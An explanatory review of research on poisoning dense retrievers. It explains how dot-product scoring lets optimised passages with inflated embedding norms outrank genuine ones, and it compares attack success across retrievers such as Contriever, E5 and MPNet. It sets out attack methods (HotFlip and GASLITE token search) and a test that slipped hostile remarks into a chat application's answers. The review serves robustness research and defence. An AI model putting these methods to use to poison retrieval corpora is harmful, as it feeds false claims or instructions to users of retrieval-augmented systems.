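# Embedding norms and the choice of similarity function in the poisoning of dense retrievers

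## How a dense retriever scores passages and how its corpus is poisoned

A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors score highest against the query's. Search engines use dense retrievers, as do chat systems that look things up before answering. Many of these systems search text that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. Researchers have shown that an attacker who adds a handful of specially written passages can get them into the results for thousands of queries, and that some retrievers are much easier to poison in this way than others. One suspected cause is the formula that compares the vectors, because with some formulas a longer vector can raise a passage's score, while others ignore length.

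### From text to a ranked list

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) sets out a design that many later retrievers follow. Its system, DPR, searches English Wikipedia, split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. A neural network called the passage encoder turns each passage into a single vector of 768 numbers, the passage's embedding. DPR computes these embeddings once, in advance, and stores them in an index. A second encoder turns each incoming question into a vector of the same size. The index software compares that vector with the stored ones and returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k list (DPR uses a k of 20 to 100).

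The comparison has to be simple because the passages are embedded before the question is known. A network that processed the question and passage together could estimate relevance more precisely, but it would have to process all 21 million passages again for every question. Comparing two vectors takes little computation, and with FAISS, an open-source library for similarity search, DPR answered 995 questions a second. The ranking uses only a passage's vector, which is produced from words chosen by whoever wrote the passage.

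### Norm, dot product and cosine similarity

A vector has a direction and a length. The length is its norm, or L2 norm. For a passage embedding p with d coordinates it is

||p|| = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_d²)

The dot product of a query embedding q and a passage embedding p multiplies the matching coordinates and adds up the results. It also equals the two norms multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors:

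q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_dp_d = ||q|| ||p|| cos θ

Cosine similarity divides the norms out again and keeps only the angle:

cos θ = (q · p) / (||q|| ||p||)

The two norms in the dot product do not have the same effect on a search. Take one query q and two passages, a and b, at angles θ_a and θ_b to it. The gap between their scores is

q · a − q · b = ||q|| (||a|| cos θ_a − ||b|| cos θ_b)

The query's norm multiplies the whole bracket, so it can widen or narrow the gap but not change which passage is ahead. The passage norms can change the order because each multiplies only one term inside the bracket. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) state as a proposition that only the passage's norm can alter a ranking at search time. An operator who wants cosine rankings therefore needs to scale only the passages to length 1, not the queries. The query's norm does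 have an effect during training, because it changes how strongly each example moves the model.

When both cosines are positive, a passage b that is less aligned with the query than passage a still has a higher dot product with it if ||b|| / ||a|| exceeds cos θ_a / cos θ_b.

For example, in two dimensions, let the query be q = (1, 0). Passage A has a short embedding about 16 degrees from the query, and passage B has a long one 53 degrees from it.

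| Passage | Vector | Norm | Cosine with q | Dot product with q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0.28) | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| B | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

B ranks first under the dot product, but A ranks first by a wide margin under cosine similarity. To win under the dot product, B has to be more than 1.6 times as long as A, which is the ratio of their cosine similarities (0.96 / 0.60), and it is 2.5 times as long. If B is shortened to a norm of 1.5 in the same direction, it becomes (0.9, 1.2), scores 0.90 and loses. Making the query ten times longer changes the scores to 9.6 for A and 15 for B but does not change their order.

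We can add a second query, r = (0, 1), and a passage C = (0.28, 0.96) that suits it well. The dot product of C with r is 0.96, while B scores 2. Under the dot product, B now beats the right passage for both queries, although it is the best match for neither. This is useful to an attacker who wants one passage to surface for many different queries. Under cosine similarity, B finishes second to the right passage each time, so it would still appear in a list of two results. Extra length raises a passage's dot product only when the cosine is positive. If the passage points away from a query, the cosine is negative and extra length lowers the dot product further.

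### Which retrievers use which score

DPR, Contriever, ANCE and Dragon+, which all appear repeatedly in the poisoning literature, rank passages by dot product. E5, MiniLM and GTR-T5 rank them by cosine similarity.

The designers' reasons for using the dot product are mostly practical. Karpukhin and colleagues needed a function that works on vectors computed in advance. They chose the dot product as the simplest candidate because, they said, the alternatives performed comparably, though in their tests only Euclidean distance did about as well and cosine did worse. Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, built Contriever on the same two-sided design, including the dot product, as the standard approach in the field. Lin, Asai and colleagues (2023) developed the model family that includes Dragon+ in *How to Train Your DRAGON*.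 They valued the dot product for its simplicity and because existing nearest-neighbour libraries can search with it directly.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, used cosine similarity to train E5, a general-purpose embedding model for search, clustering and classification. Cosine suits such a model because in many of those tasks neither text is the query, so there is no obvious reason to let the length of one text's embedding affect the score. Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, also used cosine to train GTR-T5, although it is primarily a retriever. Both teams divide the cosine by a temperature of 0.01 during training. Cosine lies between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range to separate right passages from wrong ones in the training loss, and the division stretches it to between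 −100 and 100. This doesn't change the ranking because every passage's score is scaled by the same factor.

Feng and Watanabe conclude that designers have inherited these choices "largely by convention". The record supports this, since nobody in this group seems to have considered attackers when choosing a similarity function.

Cosine is now somewhat more common than dot product among popular models. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) tested nine widely used retrievers, of which five rank by cosine and four by dot product. The two with the most downloads, MiniLM (about 301 million) and a model built on the MPNet network (about 193 million), both use cosine. Contriever had the most downloads in the dot-product group, with about 61 million. Newer embedders that start from large language models often use cosine too. For example, the one in *Training LLMs to be Better Text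 Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) uses it with a temperature of 0.05. The underlying network doesn't determine the similarity function, since the nine retrievers include a second MPNet model that uses the dot product.

A vector database has its own similarity setting, and the setting's name can be misleading. An index set to "inner product" returns cosine rankings if every stored vector has length 1. Researchers also use the term loosely. Ni and colleagues, for example, describe their model's final step as a simple dot product, although they train on the cosine. It is safer to compute the norms of the stored passage vectors. If the norms differ and the index uses the inner product, they affect the ranking. Switching such an index to cosine removes this effect, but may reduce accuracy somewhat if the model was trained for the dot product.

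### What corpus poisoning is

A person who sees ten search results can ignore one that looks odd. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the top-k passages go straight into the prompt of a language model, which writes its answer from them, and the user may never see the passages. An attacker who gets a passage into the top k can therefore give the model a false claim or an instruction to follow.

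Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used the term corpus poisoning for an attack that adds adversarial passages to the searched collection without changing the retriever. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. Earlier attacks on search had mostly edited an existing passage so that it ranked higher for one query or a few. Zhong and colleagues attempted the harder task of creating a small set of new passages that would be retrieved for a broad range of queries, including queries the attacker had never seen. They optimised each passage by replacing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time to raise its average score against a sample of queries.

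Ben-Tov and Sharif give the fullest account of what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker can insert a few passages, for instance ten into MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages drawn from web search, which is fewer than one passage in 800,000. The attacker can also read the retriever's weights and compute its gradients, which makes this a white-box attack, but cannot change the weights or read the rest of the collection. The attacker controls a passage's tokens only through its text. An optimiser works on a sequence of tokens, but the passage enters the collection as a string of characters, which the retriever may split into different tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this mismatch accounts for much of the older attack's weak performance in their tests.

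They then vary what the attacker knows about the queries. In the easiest setting, the attacker knows the exact query in advance. In the setting they consider most realistic, the attacker knows only the subject, such as Harry Potter or vaccines, and has some sample queries about it. In the hardest setting, the attacker has a sample of general queries and wants to reach every user.

The assumptions that an attacker has access to the model's weights and to user queries can both be challenged. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) repeated the attack of Zhong and colleagues in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. They objected that a real attacker often cannot know the target model and cannot realistically rely on prior knowledge of user queries, especially in privacy-focused systems. Adversarial passages made for one retriever rarely work on another. Zhong and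 colleagues measured success below 0.5% even between closely related models such as Contriever and its fine-tuned version, so an operator whose model is private and unknown has real protection against these passages. But many operators run a public model as downloaded, and for them the white-box assumption is close to accurate.

The objection about queries is weaker. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that an attacker can replace real queries on a subject with synthetic ones. Li and colleagues themselves used no queries and optimised against other passages instead. Corrupting as little as 0.01% of the collection this way sometimes still damaged search results, depending on the model and the collection's size.

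### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage appears in the top k results. For a set Q of test queries, a clean collection P and a set A of adversarial passages, it is

success rate at k = (number of queries q in Q whose top-k list from P ∪ A contains a member of A) / |Q|

Ben-Tov and Sharif call the same quantity appeared@k. A query counts once if any adversarial passage reaches the top k, regardless of how many do or where they rank. Zhong and colleagues and Li and colleagues mainly report the top 20, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif mainly report the top 10, the size of a typical first page of search results. A longer list is easier to get onto, so comparing figures across papers requires checking k.

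The test queries should also be ones the attacker did not optimise against. Zhong and colleagues built their passages from a dataset's training questions and measured success on its test questions. Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, has 3,452 test questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their subject-based attacks on eight subjects from MS MARCO, giving the attacker half of the queries on each subject and testing on the other half. They also checked for near-copies between the two halves and found that a test query was rarely as close to an attack query as a paraphrase would be. An attack on one known query has no such separation, because the attacker optimises against the same query used to test the attack.

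Success rate measures whether a planted passage reaches the list of results. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested whether it changes the answer a user receives, using OpenWebUI, a chat application with built-in retrieval. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books as its collection and planted ten adversarial passages containing a hostile remark about the hero. They had made these passages earlier from MS MARCO queries and did not adapt them to the books or to the application, which split and recombined the text before indexing it. They asked 20 questions about Harry Potter. For 65% of the questions, at least one planted passage was among the three that the application gives its language model, compared with 5% when they planted the remark without the optimised words. The answer turned negative towards the hero for 35% of the questions, and for none when they planted only the remark. OpenWebUI's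 default embedding model, MiniLM, ranks by cosine similarity, so the attack did not depend on long vectors.

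## Why optimised poison passages get long embeddings

To poison a retriever's collection, a white-box attacker searches for words whose embedding scores highly against the targeted queries. When the score is a dot product, the search can raise it by turning the passage's vector towards the query vectors or by making the passage's vector longer. In some retrievers, notably Contriever, much of the gain comes from the added length.

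A short passage can have a long embedding. Zhong and colleagues tried passages of 10, 20, 50 and 100 tokens against Contriever-MS, the version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. The success rate rose from 63.5% at 10 tokens to 81.6% at 20, and longer passages did no better.

### The attacker's objective

The attacker wants a high success rate, which means winning as many queries as possible. Ben-Tov and Sharif let ε(q) be the score of the passage that ranks k-th for query q in the clean collection, so a planted passage p wins the query if q · p is greater than ε(q).

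The attacker cannot count the wins during the search, because ε(q) depends on the unseen collection. The count also changes in jumps, so it gives a gradient-based search no slope to follow. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore replace it with the average score over a sample Q of queries, which is also the objective that Zhong and colleagues used:

average score = (1/|Q|) Σ q · p = m · p, where m = (1/|Q|) Σ q

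The vector m is the centroid of the queries. The two forms are equal because the dot product is linear, so averaging the scores gives the same number as averaging the queries and scoring the result once. The attacker therefore needs to find one text whose vector has a large dot product with m, however many queries there are.

This also makes the attack faster to compute. Li and colleagues averaged each batch of queries in advance and cut the time to craft a 50-token passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware, with broadly similar success. Computing time is therefore not a reliable deterrent.

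The average is an imperfect but good proxy for the count. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, a passage's appearances in the top 10 for unseen queries rose with the objective throughout the search. But once a passage's score for a query passes ε(q), raising it further increases the average without increasing the count. A search that maximises the average can therefore keep lengthening the passage's embedding after the passage has passed that threshold.

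To plant several passages, the attacker divides the queries into groups with similar embeddings and runs a separate search against each group's centroid. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, which means no known fast method solves every case, so they use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A passage can align more closely with a narrow group than with a broad one, but the objective has the same form and still favours long embeddings.

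### How the search finds the words

If attackers could choose the embedding directly, they could multiply m by a large number, but they can only choose words. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, put the number of possible 30-token passages at about 10¹³⁵ for a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, which is too many to try them all.

Zhong and colleagues chose each replacement token with HotFlip, a method that other researchers had originally built to attack text classifiers. The search starts from an ordinary passage. Each token enters the network as a vector, and the gradient of the objective with respect to that vector shows roughly how the score would change if the vector moved. Taking the dot product of this gradient with every token vector in the vocabulary gives a rough ranking of all possible replacements with little computation. The search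 then runs the top candidates through the retriever to compute their true scores, and keeps the best one if it improves the score. It then repeats the process at another random position.

The check against true scores is necessary because the gradient ranks replacements only roughly. Su and colleagues found that the best replacement ranked first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. They also noted that HotFlip can return repeatedly to positions where no replacement helps. Their method takes candidates from every position at once and looks further down the ranking if none of those candidates improves the score.

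One of their baselines ignores the gradient and tries random tokens. Against Contriever, a single passage made this way reached the top 20 for about 80% of test questions from Natural Questions, compared with 91% for HotFlip. (They searched a reduced collection of 10,000 passages, which makes the top 20 easier to reach.) Against ANCE, the figures were 31% for random replacement and 66% for HotFlip. If such a crude search can find high-scoring texts for Contriever, there must be many of them. Long embeddings would explain this, although the experiment compared success rates, not norms.

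Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, is a stronger search of the same kind. It changes several tokens for each gradient it computes, and it averages the gradient over slight variations of the passage to rank replacements more reliably. It also discards any token sequence that would change when converted to text and back. In a test against E5, removing any one of these improvements reduced success by between 5% and 16%.

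Researchers still use gradient-based poisoning to stress-test new models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) applies it to retrievers built on large language models. It excludes the keyword formula BM25, which has no learned parameters for the attack to exploit.

When HotFlip or GASLITE, in its basic form, produces long vectors, they result from the objective and the encoder. Neither method explicitly searches for them.

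### Why the dot product rewards length

For any passage with a positive cosine to the centroid, the logarithm of the objective splits into a sum:

log(m · p) = log ||m|| + log ||p|| + log cos(m, p)

The term log ||m|| depends only on the queries, so the attacker can influence only the passage's norm and its cosine with m. Making the passage vector 10% longer raises the score as much as raising the cosine by 10%.

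A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a passage that starts at 0.5 can at most double its score by changing direction. When the queries are varied, even the best-placed passage remains at an angle to most of them. For the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the earlier example, the highest possible average cosine is 0.71. The norm has no such geometric limit and is bounded only by what the encoder can output for some sequence of tokens.

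Zhong and colleagues argued that an attacker should concentrate mainly on producing embeddings with large norms, because no passage can have an angle of zero to every query in a wide set.

Optimising the dot product can lengthen a passage's embedding without the attacker intending it. The gradient of m · p with respect to p is always m. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, this gradient has a component of size ||m|| cos θ along p, which lengthens it, and a component of size ||m|| sin θ perpendicular to p, which turns it. At 60 degrees the turning component is larger, by 0.87 to 0.50. At 30 degrees the proportions are reversed, and at full alignment only the lengthening component remains. A search on the dot product therefore leans more towards length as the passage's direction improves, provided that the encoder has words which produce longer vectors. Under cosine similarity, the gradient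 never has a component along p, and it vanishes once the vectors align.

Zhong and colleagues' argument requires an encoder that can produce long vectors. The cosine cannot exceed 1 in any dot-product retriever, but how far the norm can rise depends on the encoder, and they showed long adversarial vectors only for Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif make a stronger theoretical claim, that a passage with a very large norm could be a top result for any query. This claim also assumes an encoder that can produce such a vector, and it strictly holds only for queries with which the passage has a positive cosine.

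### How long the vectors get

Li and colleagues compared two dot-product retrievers on ArguAna, a collection of 8,674 passages of argument. With Contriever, adversarial passages had an average embedding norm of 8.51, against 1.69 for ordinary passages. With Dragon+, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65.

The raw norms of different models are not comparable, because each model has its own scale. What matters is the ratio, which is about 5.0 for Contriever and 1.08 for Dragon+. In the logarithmic sum, length adds about 1.62 to the score in Contriever and only 0.08 in Dragon+. To match an ordinary passage of average norm, an adversarial passage needs that passage's cosine divided by the ratio:

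| Cosine of the ordinary passage | Cosine needed with Contriever | Cosine needed with Dragon+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Under dot-product scoring, a Contriever passage with a norm of 8.51 needs a cosine of only 0.20 with the query, an angle of about 78 degrees, to match the score of an ordinary passage perfectly aligned with the query. With Dragon+, a poison passage still needs about 93% of the ordinary passage's cosine to match its score.

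Li and colleagues suggest that the small increase contributes to Dragon+'s robustness, but describe the wider link between norm and robustness as an intuition they have yet to test. They measured the norms in their query-free attack, so the norms could differ in an attack aimed at queries.

Nor is an 8% gain in norm necessarily small. Its value depends on how closely a model's scores crowd together, and in ANCE they crowd very closely. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked 50 individual queries with passages that opened with a fixed hostile message. They measured the average score of the message alone, of the message with the query pasted in after it, and of the message followed by optimised words. The results for the four dot-product retrievers were:

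| Retriever | Message alone | With query pasted in | With HotFlip | With GASLITE | GASLITE score divided by pasted-query score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.46 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| Contriever-MS | 0.49 | 1.62 | 1.95 | 3.65 | 2.25 |
| MPNet (dot-product version) | 5.9 | 27.1 | 38.1 | 41.2 | 1.52 |
| ANCE | 698 | 710 | 719 | 719 | 1.01 |

In ANCE, the message alone scores 698, and the best attack scores only 3% more. A 3% increase in norm would therefore raise the score as much as replacing an irrelevant message with a fully optimised passage. Dragon+'s 8% difference in norm could matter a good deal if its scores are similarly close together, but the average norms alone don't show whether they are.

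The table gives scores, not norms, but the scores limit how much direction can explain. Better direction alone could multiply Contriever's score by 2.45 only if the passage with the query pasted in had a cosine of at most 0.41 to that query. For the five cosine retrievers in the same experiment, such passages had average cosines between 0.60 and 0.88. If Contriever is at all similar, a large part of its gain must come from length. Direction alone could account for the 52% rise in the dot-product version of MPNet's score, since the cosine version's score rose by 59% in the same test, from 0.60 to 0.96.

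In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's worked examples, the query to Contriever-MS was for the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse. The query's dot product with itself was 2.36, so its norm is √2.36, or about 1.53. The adversarial passage scored 4.29. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two norms, so the passage's norm must be at least 4.29 / 1.53, or about 2.8, and it is larger still if the two vectors aren't perfectly aligned. The longest ordinary passages in Contriever-MS have norms of around 2. The best genuine answer scored 1.97, less than half the planted passage's score, so the search kept raising that score well after the passage already outranked the genuine answer. When they attacked the same query in E5, which ranks by cosine, the planted passage scored 0.98 and the genuine answer 0.91.

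This attack targeted a single query, so the attacker could in principle bring the angle close to zero. The vector became long anyway, even though the argument from a wide set of queries does not apply here. Norm inflation follows from an objective that rewards length and an encoder that can produce long vectors, even when the target is not difficult.

HotFlip scored lower on Contriever than simply pasting in the query, which Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute mainly to the mismatch between optimised tokens and posted text. The same mismatch may affect the ArguAna norms, because Li and colleagues reproduced the older attack, which assumes direct control over the tokens. The average norm of 8.51 could therefore overstate what the attack achieves with text that someone actually posts. GASLITE's passages keep their tokens when converted to text, so the mismatch does not affect its results.

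Ben-Tov and Sharif also plotted the norms of the passages from their subject-based attacks. These adversarial passages had larger norms than ordinary ones, and the attack succeeded more often on models where the norms were larger. But this pattern comes from four dot-product retrievers, two of which are versions of Contriever, so it is weak evidence on its own.

A hypothetical attack used as a benchmark for GASLITE gives a better test of length. It skips the search for words and places a vector exactly in the centroid's direction, with a norm equal to the 99th percentile of ordinary passages. On Contriever-MS, real GASLITE passages did better than this vector. Their directions were limited to those that actual words could produce, but their norms could exceed the ordinary range. The comparison isn't perfect, because the direction with the best average score doesn't always reach the top 10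 for the most queries. Still, the result is hard to explain without some effect of embedding length.

### What permits or limits length in an encoder

Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open which features let Contriever produce such long vectors and which limit vector length in the dot-product version of MPNet. The design of these models suggests some answers, but these are inferences, not experimental findings.

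Layer normalisation is the most likely limit on the norm of an embedding. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Before the scale and shift, every vector with d coordinates has a norm of √d, which is about 27.7 for the 768 coordinates that ANCE uses. The scale and shift allow some variation, but they are fixed after training, so the norm has an upper bound.

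ANCE's last step is layer normalisation. Without the learned scale and shift, no dot product between two of its vectors could exceed 27.7², or 768. The actual limit depends on the learned values, but ANCE's scores of 698 to 719 look like those of a model whose vectors all have nearly the same length. HotFlip and GASLITE also finish within 0.1% of each other on ANCE, as one would expect if both had come close to the limit.

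Contriever has no such final step. It makes a passage embedding by mean pooling, which means averaging the output vectors of all the tokens. In BERT, the network on which Contriever is built, each of those token vectors has already passed through layer normalisation, so none of them can be extremely long. Their average can still vary a great deal, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out. If n token vectors each have norm L and an average cosine of c between pairs, then

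norm of the average = L √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) c)

The average of 50 token vectors has a norm of 0.14 L if the vectors are unrelated (c = 0) and L, about seven times as much, if they all point the same way (c = 1). Choosing every token to raise one score may well produce vectors that point in much more similar directions than those of ordinary prose. This could allow the fivefold increase on ArguAna without any single token vector being unusually long.

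The ArguAna comparison may be flawed because, under the formula, shorter texts have fewer token vectors to cancel out. The adversarial passages had 50 tokens, while ArguAna's own passages average 167 words. If the token vectors were unrelated, this difference would make the adversarial passages' embeddings about twice as long, which could explain part of the gap but not a factor of five. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept their passages within the usual length range for MS MARCO, so text length is unlikely to explain their results.

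The dot-product version of MPNet uses the output vector of a special token at the start of the text, taken straight from the last layer's normalisation. With no averaging, token vectors can't cancel each other out, so an attacker has little to gain from making them agree. ANCE also starts from this first token, then applies its own final steps. Pooling would explain why attacks lengthen embeddings so easily in the two Contriever models but not in the other two. However, Contriever and Contriever-MS come from the same family, so any other peculiarity of that family would fit the measurements equally well.

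Training may also contribute. A dot-product retriever learns to score the right passage for a query above wrong ones, and it can use the norm to do so. Feng and Watanabe argue that a document's norm can encode how strongly relevant it is, which helps ranking, so there is no general reason for training to make all norms equal. Training does discourage very large norms, because a passage that is the right answer to one query usually serves as a wrong answer to many others, and a very long vector would score highly on many of those too, increasing the loss. But this pressure acts only on texts in the training data. The loss does not directly control the norm of word strings that no person would write, such as those HotFlip and GASLITE produce.

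Contriever's fine-tuning on MS MARCO partly supports this view. The model trained on hundreds of thousands of real queries, yet GASLITE still scored more than twice as high as the pasted query on the fine-tuned version. Ordinary further training evidently did not stop optimised passages from getting long embeddings.

The retrievers in these comparisons differ in pooling, training data and training method, so the results cannot separate the effects of each. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of one network on the same data, with layer normalisation after pooling in only one of them, and then attack both. This would also show how much limiting the norms reduces ordinary accuracy, since nearly constant norms can no longer reflect relevance.

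## How far vulnerability differs between dot-product and cosine retrievers

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product retrievers are easier to poison than cosine retrievers, though they present this as a correlation and leave its cause to later research. The average difference in their figures is large, but most of it comes from two closely related models, Contriever and Contriever-MS. The other dot-product retrievers they tested fall in the middle of the range for cosine retrievers.

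### Nine retrievers under one attack

The comparison covers GASLITE attacks on four dot-product and five cosine retrievers, with MS MARCO as the collection. Eight of the nine models have 109 to 125 million parameters (MiniLM has 23 million), so size is unlikely to explain the results.

When the attacker knows the exact query, the similarity function doesn't affect whether the attack succeeds. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacks on 50 known queries, the planted passage ranked first for every query on all nine models.

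Retrievers differ in vulnerability once the attacker has to reach unseen queries. The table gives top-10 success rates on these queries, in per cent. The one-subject figures are averages over eight subjects, and the general queries are about 7,000 varied searches.

| Retriever | Score | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | General queries, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
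| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| MPNet (dot-product version) | Dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| MPNet (cosine version) | Cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

The two Contriever models are the most vulnerable in every column. Among the remaining models, the dot-product and cosine groups overlap. Arctic (a retriever from Snowflake) and E5 rank by cosine, but on one-subject queries they are more vulnerable than ANCE and the dot-product version of MPNet. The other three cosine retrievers are less vulnerable.

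Arctic also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without optimisation. When Ben-Tov and Sharif filled 100 passages with pasted-together sample queries, the passages reached the top 10 for 8% of general queries on Arctic, compared with less than 0.5% on each of the other eight models.

All these figures concern the first ten results. With ten GASLITE passages on one subject, a planted passage reached the top 100 for almost every query on all nine models. Some systems retrieve 100 candidates and then rerank them with a more precise model, and cosine scoring gives these systems little protection at the first step.

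### How much of the difference comes from Contriever

The group averages depend heavily on which models they include:

| Group | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | General queries, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, all four | 63.3 | 79.1 | 41.5 |
| Dot product, without the two Contriever models | 27.0 | 58.3 | 9.3 |
| Cosine, all five | 25.7 | 51.7 | 6.6 |
| Cosine, without E5 and Arctic | 11.5 | 36.5 | 1.6 |

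With ten passages, the dot-product retrievers average 79% and the cosine retrievers 52%, a difference of 27 points. Excluding the two Contriever models lowers the dot-product average to 58% and reduces the difference to between six and seven points. With one passage, the same exclusion reduces the difference from 38 points to about one. The remaining differences are smaller than the variation between subjects. In the ten-passage test, the standard deviation across the eight subjects was between 8 and 15 points for each of the seven other retrievers.

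However, leaving out the two most vulnerable dot-product retrievers while keeping every cosine one is lopsided. E5 and Arctic are related too, since Arctic's developers trained it on top of E5. If we also leave out that pair, the cosine average with ten passages drops to 36.5%, and the dot-product retrievers are again clearly more vulnerable, by 22 percentage points. But this comparison has only two models in one group and three in the other.

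Nine models are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for this difference. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine carry the dot-product label. In 12 of them, the chosen models rank at least as high overall in vulnerability as the real dot-product retrievers do with ten passages. Chance would therefore produce a pattern at least this strong about 10% of the time, or about 20% if we count the two Contriever models as one.

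Setting Contriever aside would also exclude the clearest example of the weakness that the claim is about, which is its long adversarial embeddings. Contriever is popular, so its weakness matters in practice even if few other retrievers share it.

Embedding length may not be the only reason Contriever is vulnerable. It is the only one of the nine models not trained on MS MARCO, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that retrievers are easier to attack on queries unlike their training data. A single passage of pasted sample queries reached the top 10 for 16% of one-subject queries on Contriever and for none on the other eight models. Contriever-MS, which was trained on MS MARCO, resists general attacks much better, with a 54% attack success rate compared with 94% for Contriever. But the extra training made almost no difference on one-subject queries, so unfamiliar queries cannot be the whole explanation.

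Ben-Tov and Sharif's hypothetical attack, which places vectors directly instead of searching for words, helps to separate the model's weakness from the limits of the search. These are its results on general queries with 100 vectors, next to those of real GASLITE passages:

| Retriever | Hypothetical vectors | Real passages | Real as a share of hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96.1 | 93.6 | 97% |
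| Contriever-MS | 62.0 | 53.9 | 87% |
| ANCE | 39.0 | 12.9 | 33% |
| MPNet (dot-product version) | 18.5 | 5.7 | 31% |
| Arctic | 81.1 | 18.6 | 23% |
| E5 | 47.1 | 9.5 | 20% |
| GTR-T5 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 30% |
| MiniLM | 1.3 | 0.9 | 72% |
| MPNet (cosine version) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 46% |

Without the two Contriever models, the hypothetical attack averages 29% on dot-product retrievers and 28% on cosine retrievers. Arctic, at 81%, is more vulnerable to it than Contriever-MS. Real passages come close to the hypothetical result on both Contriever models but fall far short of it on Arctic and E5. One likely reason is that under dot product, but not cosine similarity, a larger embedding norm can make up for a direction that no text quite matches. A better search method could therefore raise success rates substantially on Arctic and E5, but hardly at all on Contriever. Some of the gap between the groups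 reflects the limits of current attacks, and defenders can't count on those limits lasting.

A dot product makes a retriever much easier to poison when its encoder gives optimised text unusually long vectors, as Contriever's does. For other retrievers, knowing whether they use a dot product or cosine does little to predict how vulnerable they are. E5 and Arctic are vulnerable for a different reason, which Ben-Tov and Sharif link to embeddings crowding into a narrow range of directions.

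### The two MPNet models

The two versions of MPNet are the most closely matched pair in the comparison. They have the same underlying network and embedding size, and they are about equally good at ordinary search. On MS MARCO, the dot-product version scores 40.7 and the cosine version 39.7 on nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 100.

The dot-product version is much more vulnerable than the cosine version. Ten poisoned passages on one subject succeed for 55.6% of queries with the dot product and 26.5% with cosine. A single passage succeeds for 24.7% and 5.0%, respectively. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence against using the dot product.

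But the models also differ in pooling, since only the cosine version averages its token vectors, and in how their developers fine-tuned them. Either difference could change how close the embeddings of related queries are to each other, and so how many queries one passage can reach.

Inflated norms probably do not explain most of the gap. The hypothetical attack, which uses planted vectors with norms that ordinary passages also reach, succeeds for 18.5% of general queries on the dot-product version and 1.1% on the cosine version. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that passages crafted against one version could work against the other. A passage can succeed on the cosine version only through its direction, so the two models seem to share some weak directions. To isolate the effect of the similarity function, a researcher would have to change only that function and keep pooling and training the same.

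### Earlier tests on dot-product retrievers alone

Contriever stood out in the first tests of corpus poisoning too. Zhong and colleagues attacked five single-vector retrievers, all of which rank by dot product, and Li and colleagues later reran the same code. The table gives top-20 success rates, in per cent, with 50 planted passages. NQ stands for Natural Questions.

| Retriever | NQ, 2023 | NQ, 2025 rerun | MS MARCO, 2023 | MS MARCO, 2025 rerun |
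|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Contriever-MS | 80.9 | 96.0 | 34.9 | 95.3 |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| DPR (trained on several datasets) | 28.3 | 24.4 | 16.3 | 25.6 |
| DPR (trained on NQ) | 18.8 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 4.7 |

All five models use the same similarity function, yet the attack's success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 19% to 99% in 2023. This range is far wider than the average difference between dot-product and cosine retrievers in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. But when Zhong and colleagues planted 500 passages in the Natural Questions collection, the attack succeeded for at least half of the test questions on every model.

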